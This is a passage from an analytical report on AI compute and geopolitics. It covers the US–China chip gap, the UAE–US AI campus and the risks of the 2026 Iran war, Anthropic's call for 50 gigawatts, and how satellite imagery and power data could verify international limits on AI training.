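For now, the gap between the two countries' models may be widening. The AI Futures Project's scenario has China three to six months behind through 2028, while *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Before about 2030, chip supply is a much better guide to who will lead than electricity supply. Forecasts for later years depend on how well export controls work, which is harder to predict than how many power plants China will build.

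### The Gulf states' offer

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have energy and capital but can't make advanced chips, so their plans depend on American export licences. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus, which starts with a 1-gigawatt data centre, as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, heads a consortium for the project that includes American partners. The UAE also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as its own and to stop chips from being passed on to other countries.

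The United States has gradually allowed exports of AI chips to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. At about 2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, each company's chips would need about 70 megawatts. American export licences can therefore limit a Gulf site even when it has plenty of electricity.

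Construction in the UAE has been quick. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that workers had completed two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts by early December 2026, 19 months after the announcement, though a completed building may still lack chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre typically takes 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI sites.

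In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, more than the $441 million cost of doubling its electricity price. Before accounting for any effects of war, the model ranks the UAE first among ten countries, with returns 3.5% higher than in the United States.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran put that lead at risk. It disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle building materials, and Iran's military publicly threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE. One estimate put the price of $100 million of war insurance at $5 million, 19 times as much as before. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two cases:

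| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Returns compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The researchers had little data on the war's effects and call the results highly uncertain. The model also describes a 100-megawatt site, and a gigawatt campus would be a more tempting target. At $30 billion per gigawatt, annual insurance at 1% would cost $300 million per gigawatt.

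The UAE's spare power also has limits. At its full size of 5 gigawatts, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The same amount would be about 1% of average US generation.

Dependence on one supplier is another weakness. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that trouble at Nvidia could complicate both countries' plans. But Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, thinks uncertainty over American policy could give Gulf companies an advantage.

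The deals also give the Gulf states some power over American companies. A government can tax, inspect or shut down a data centre on its territory, even a foreign-operated one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to oil exporters' influence and note that a country with only a few per cent of the world's computing capacity could do real harm by cutting it off. They want democracies to build more data centres together so that the United States relies less on Gulf autocracies. This would require much faster permitting, since the European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing.

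### Anthropic's call for 50 gigawatts

AI companies cite the comparison with China when asking their government for help. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) argued that the United States needed at least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028 to keep its lead. Anthropic expected to use a 2-gigawatt data centre for one training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. If a handful of companies did the same, training the leading models would take 20–25 gigawatts, and most of the rest would go to inference.

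Anthropic contrasted the more than 400 gigawatts that China had added in a year with several dozen in the United States, and China's construction permits, which take three to six months, with American reviews that take years. It asked the government to:

- lease federal land, where developers could avoid state and local zoning
- carry out one environmental review covering many data centres
- use federal powers to speed up transmission lines
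- require utilities to connect sites that are critical to national security
- support manufacturers with loans and keep reserves of transformers and turbines.

Anthropic would be one of the few companies to use these sites, so it had a strong commercial interest in the proposals. Its forecasts also relied partly on internal research that outsiders can't check. Under the proposals, taxpayers would carry some of the risk, and local residents would lose some of their say over nearby development.

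The forecast of total demand still looks reasonable. If the United States had about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, growth of 60–70% a year would take it past 50 gigawatts during 2028. But the forecast for a single run looks too high. EPRI's growth rates imply 1.3 to 3.3 gigawatts for the largest run in mid-2028, and the largest site now under construction should need only about 2.7 gigawatts that year.

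The comparison with China adds little to the case for faster grid connections. Chinese power plants mostly serve factories, homes and cars, and the United States doesn't need to match China's growth in generation to power its own chips. American companies' demand for electricity would justify faster connections even if China were building no power plants, though it wouldn't necessarily justify public money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want faster approvals, but they advise governments against subsidising such a profitable industry. They suggest offering faster approvals in return for clean energy or investment in the grid.

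### What outsiders can see

If countries agreed to limit training, each would want to check that the others were complying. They can do some of this by satellite, without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's analysts followed construction at Horinger from land clearing in October 2023 to the opening of the third AI building in August 2026. Water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that a building was running. Coloured ghost images around the cooling fans also suggested this, because they appear when the blades move while the satellite is recording different colours. A crane over another building suggested that it was unfinished.

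Images can also help distinguish AI sites from ordinary ones. Horinger's northern buildings look almost identical to the others but have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers use more than ten times the industry average power for the same amount of space, so the analysts concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to contain powerful AI chips. Floor area is a poor guide to how many AI chips a site holds. Li describes a hall in Zhengzhou of only about 2,000 square metres that holds a cluster of 100,000.

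The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared satellite images with public claims about Colossus in Memphis and a site in Ajman, in the UAE. The researchers found that company announcements didn't always match the activity on the ground, and they recommend using satellite images as an independent check alongside other evidence. An inspector who relied only on companies' timelines or building permits could be badly misled.

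Images show much less about the computing inside. Analysts can usually estimate a site's IT power to within a factor of 1.4, but their highest estimate of Horinger's computing capacity is four times their lowest, because they must guess which chips it uses and how many. Each image also captures only a single moment. Epoch AI's timeline for Horinger's first building has no observation between June 2025 and March 2026, a gap long enough for two 100-day training runs. An agreement would need far more frequent images, or meters on the site.

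Working chips give off heat, but cooling equipment also runs harder in hot weather, so counting the running fans gives only a rough estimate of how many chips are busy.

### Training or serving users

Power, heat and images can't show whether a site is training a model or serving users, which is their most important limitation. Huawei designed the servers at Horinger to do both.

A continuous record of a site's power draw would give better clues about whether it is training a model or serving users, even if batteries hid the fast swings of a training run. Users' requests rise and fall over the day, while a pretraining run draws power at a fairly steady average. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish, because much of it is inference. A site where a model is trained by attempting millions of programming tasks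 could look the same from outside as one where it writes code for customers.

Satellite images also cannot show who is using the chips. An agreement that covered only sites in China would miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which are equivalent to a million H100s.

Power is therefore much better evidence of compliance with some agreements than with others. Countries could check fairly easily that nobody was building new gigawatt sites, as the domestic moratoria would require, or that a site had been switched off. A site without power needs no cooling, so its fans should stop and the vapour should disappear. Checking an agreement that banned large training runs but let companies keep serving users would require access to the site, for example to inspect the chips and see records of what they were doing.

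A limit in megawatts would also be hard to negotiate. At current efficiencies, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in the United States and 480,000 at Horinger in China. China would have good reason to reject a limit that allowed the United States 2.5 times as much computation, and to ask for a limit in FLOP instead. Inspectors can't measure FLOP from outside a data center, so this fairer limit would need more intrusive checks.

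### If training becomes frugal or dispersed

Power use is good evidence of AI training only while the training runs that worry governments are large. At the central rate of progress, a run that needs a gigawatt today would need about 14 megawatts in three years. On chips as inefficient as Huawei's current ones, it would need about 35 megawatts, less than the IT power of Horinger's first building. China's chip shortage would then no longer prevent it from training a model as good as today's best, but would still make it hard for China to match the newest American models.

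Strict agreements would cover clusters too small for satellites to find by their cooling equipment. In November 2025 MIRI proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. A run at that limit would draw about 0.2 megawatts for 100 days on Nvidia's GB200 racks. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 21 kilowatts, as much as 17 American homes. To find clusters this small, inspectors would have to track the chips from the factory.

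Satellites might find every building used in a dispersed training run, but they couldn't show that 25 modest sites were training one model together. The 23-site design for a ten-gigawatt run would need thousands of kilometres of new cable, which would leave construction records, but methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo can use ordinary links between data centres. A company could also put some of the sites in countries that had not signed the agreement.

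Inspectors could still detect such a run if they knew where the chips were and could examine the traffic between sites. Both are easier while most chips are in a few hundred large buildings than after companies have moved them into thousands of small ones. Countries that want to be able to limit training in the 2030s therefore have reason to start recording chip sales and locations now, even if they haven't yet agreed on a limit.
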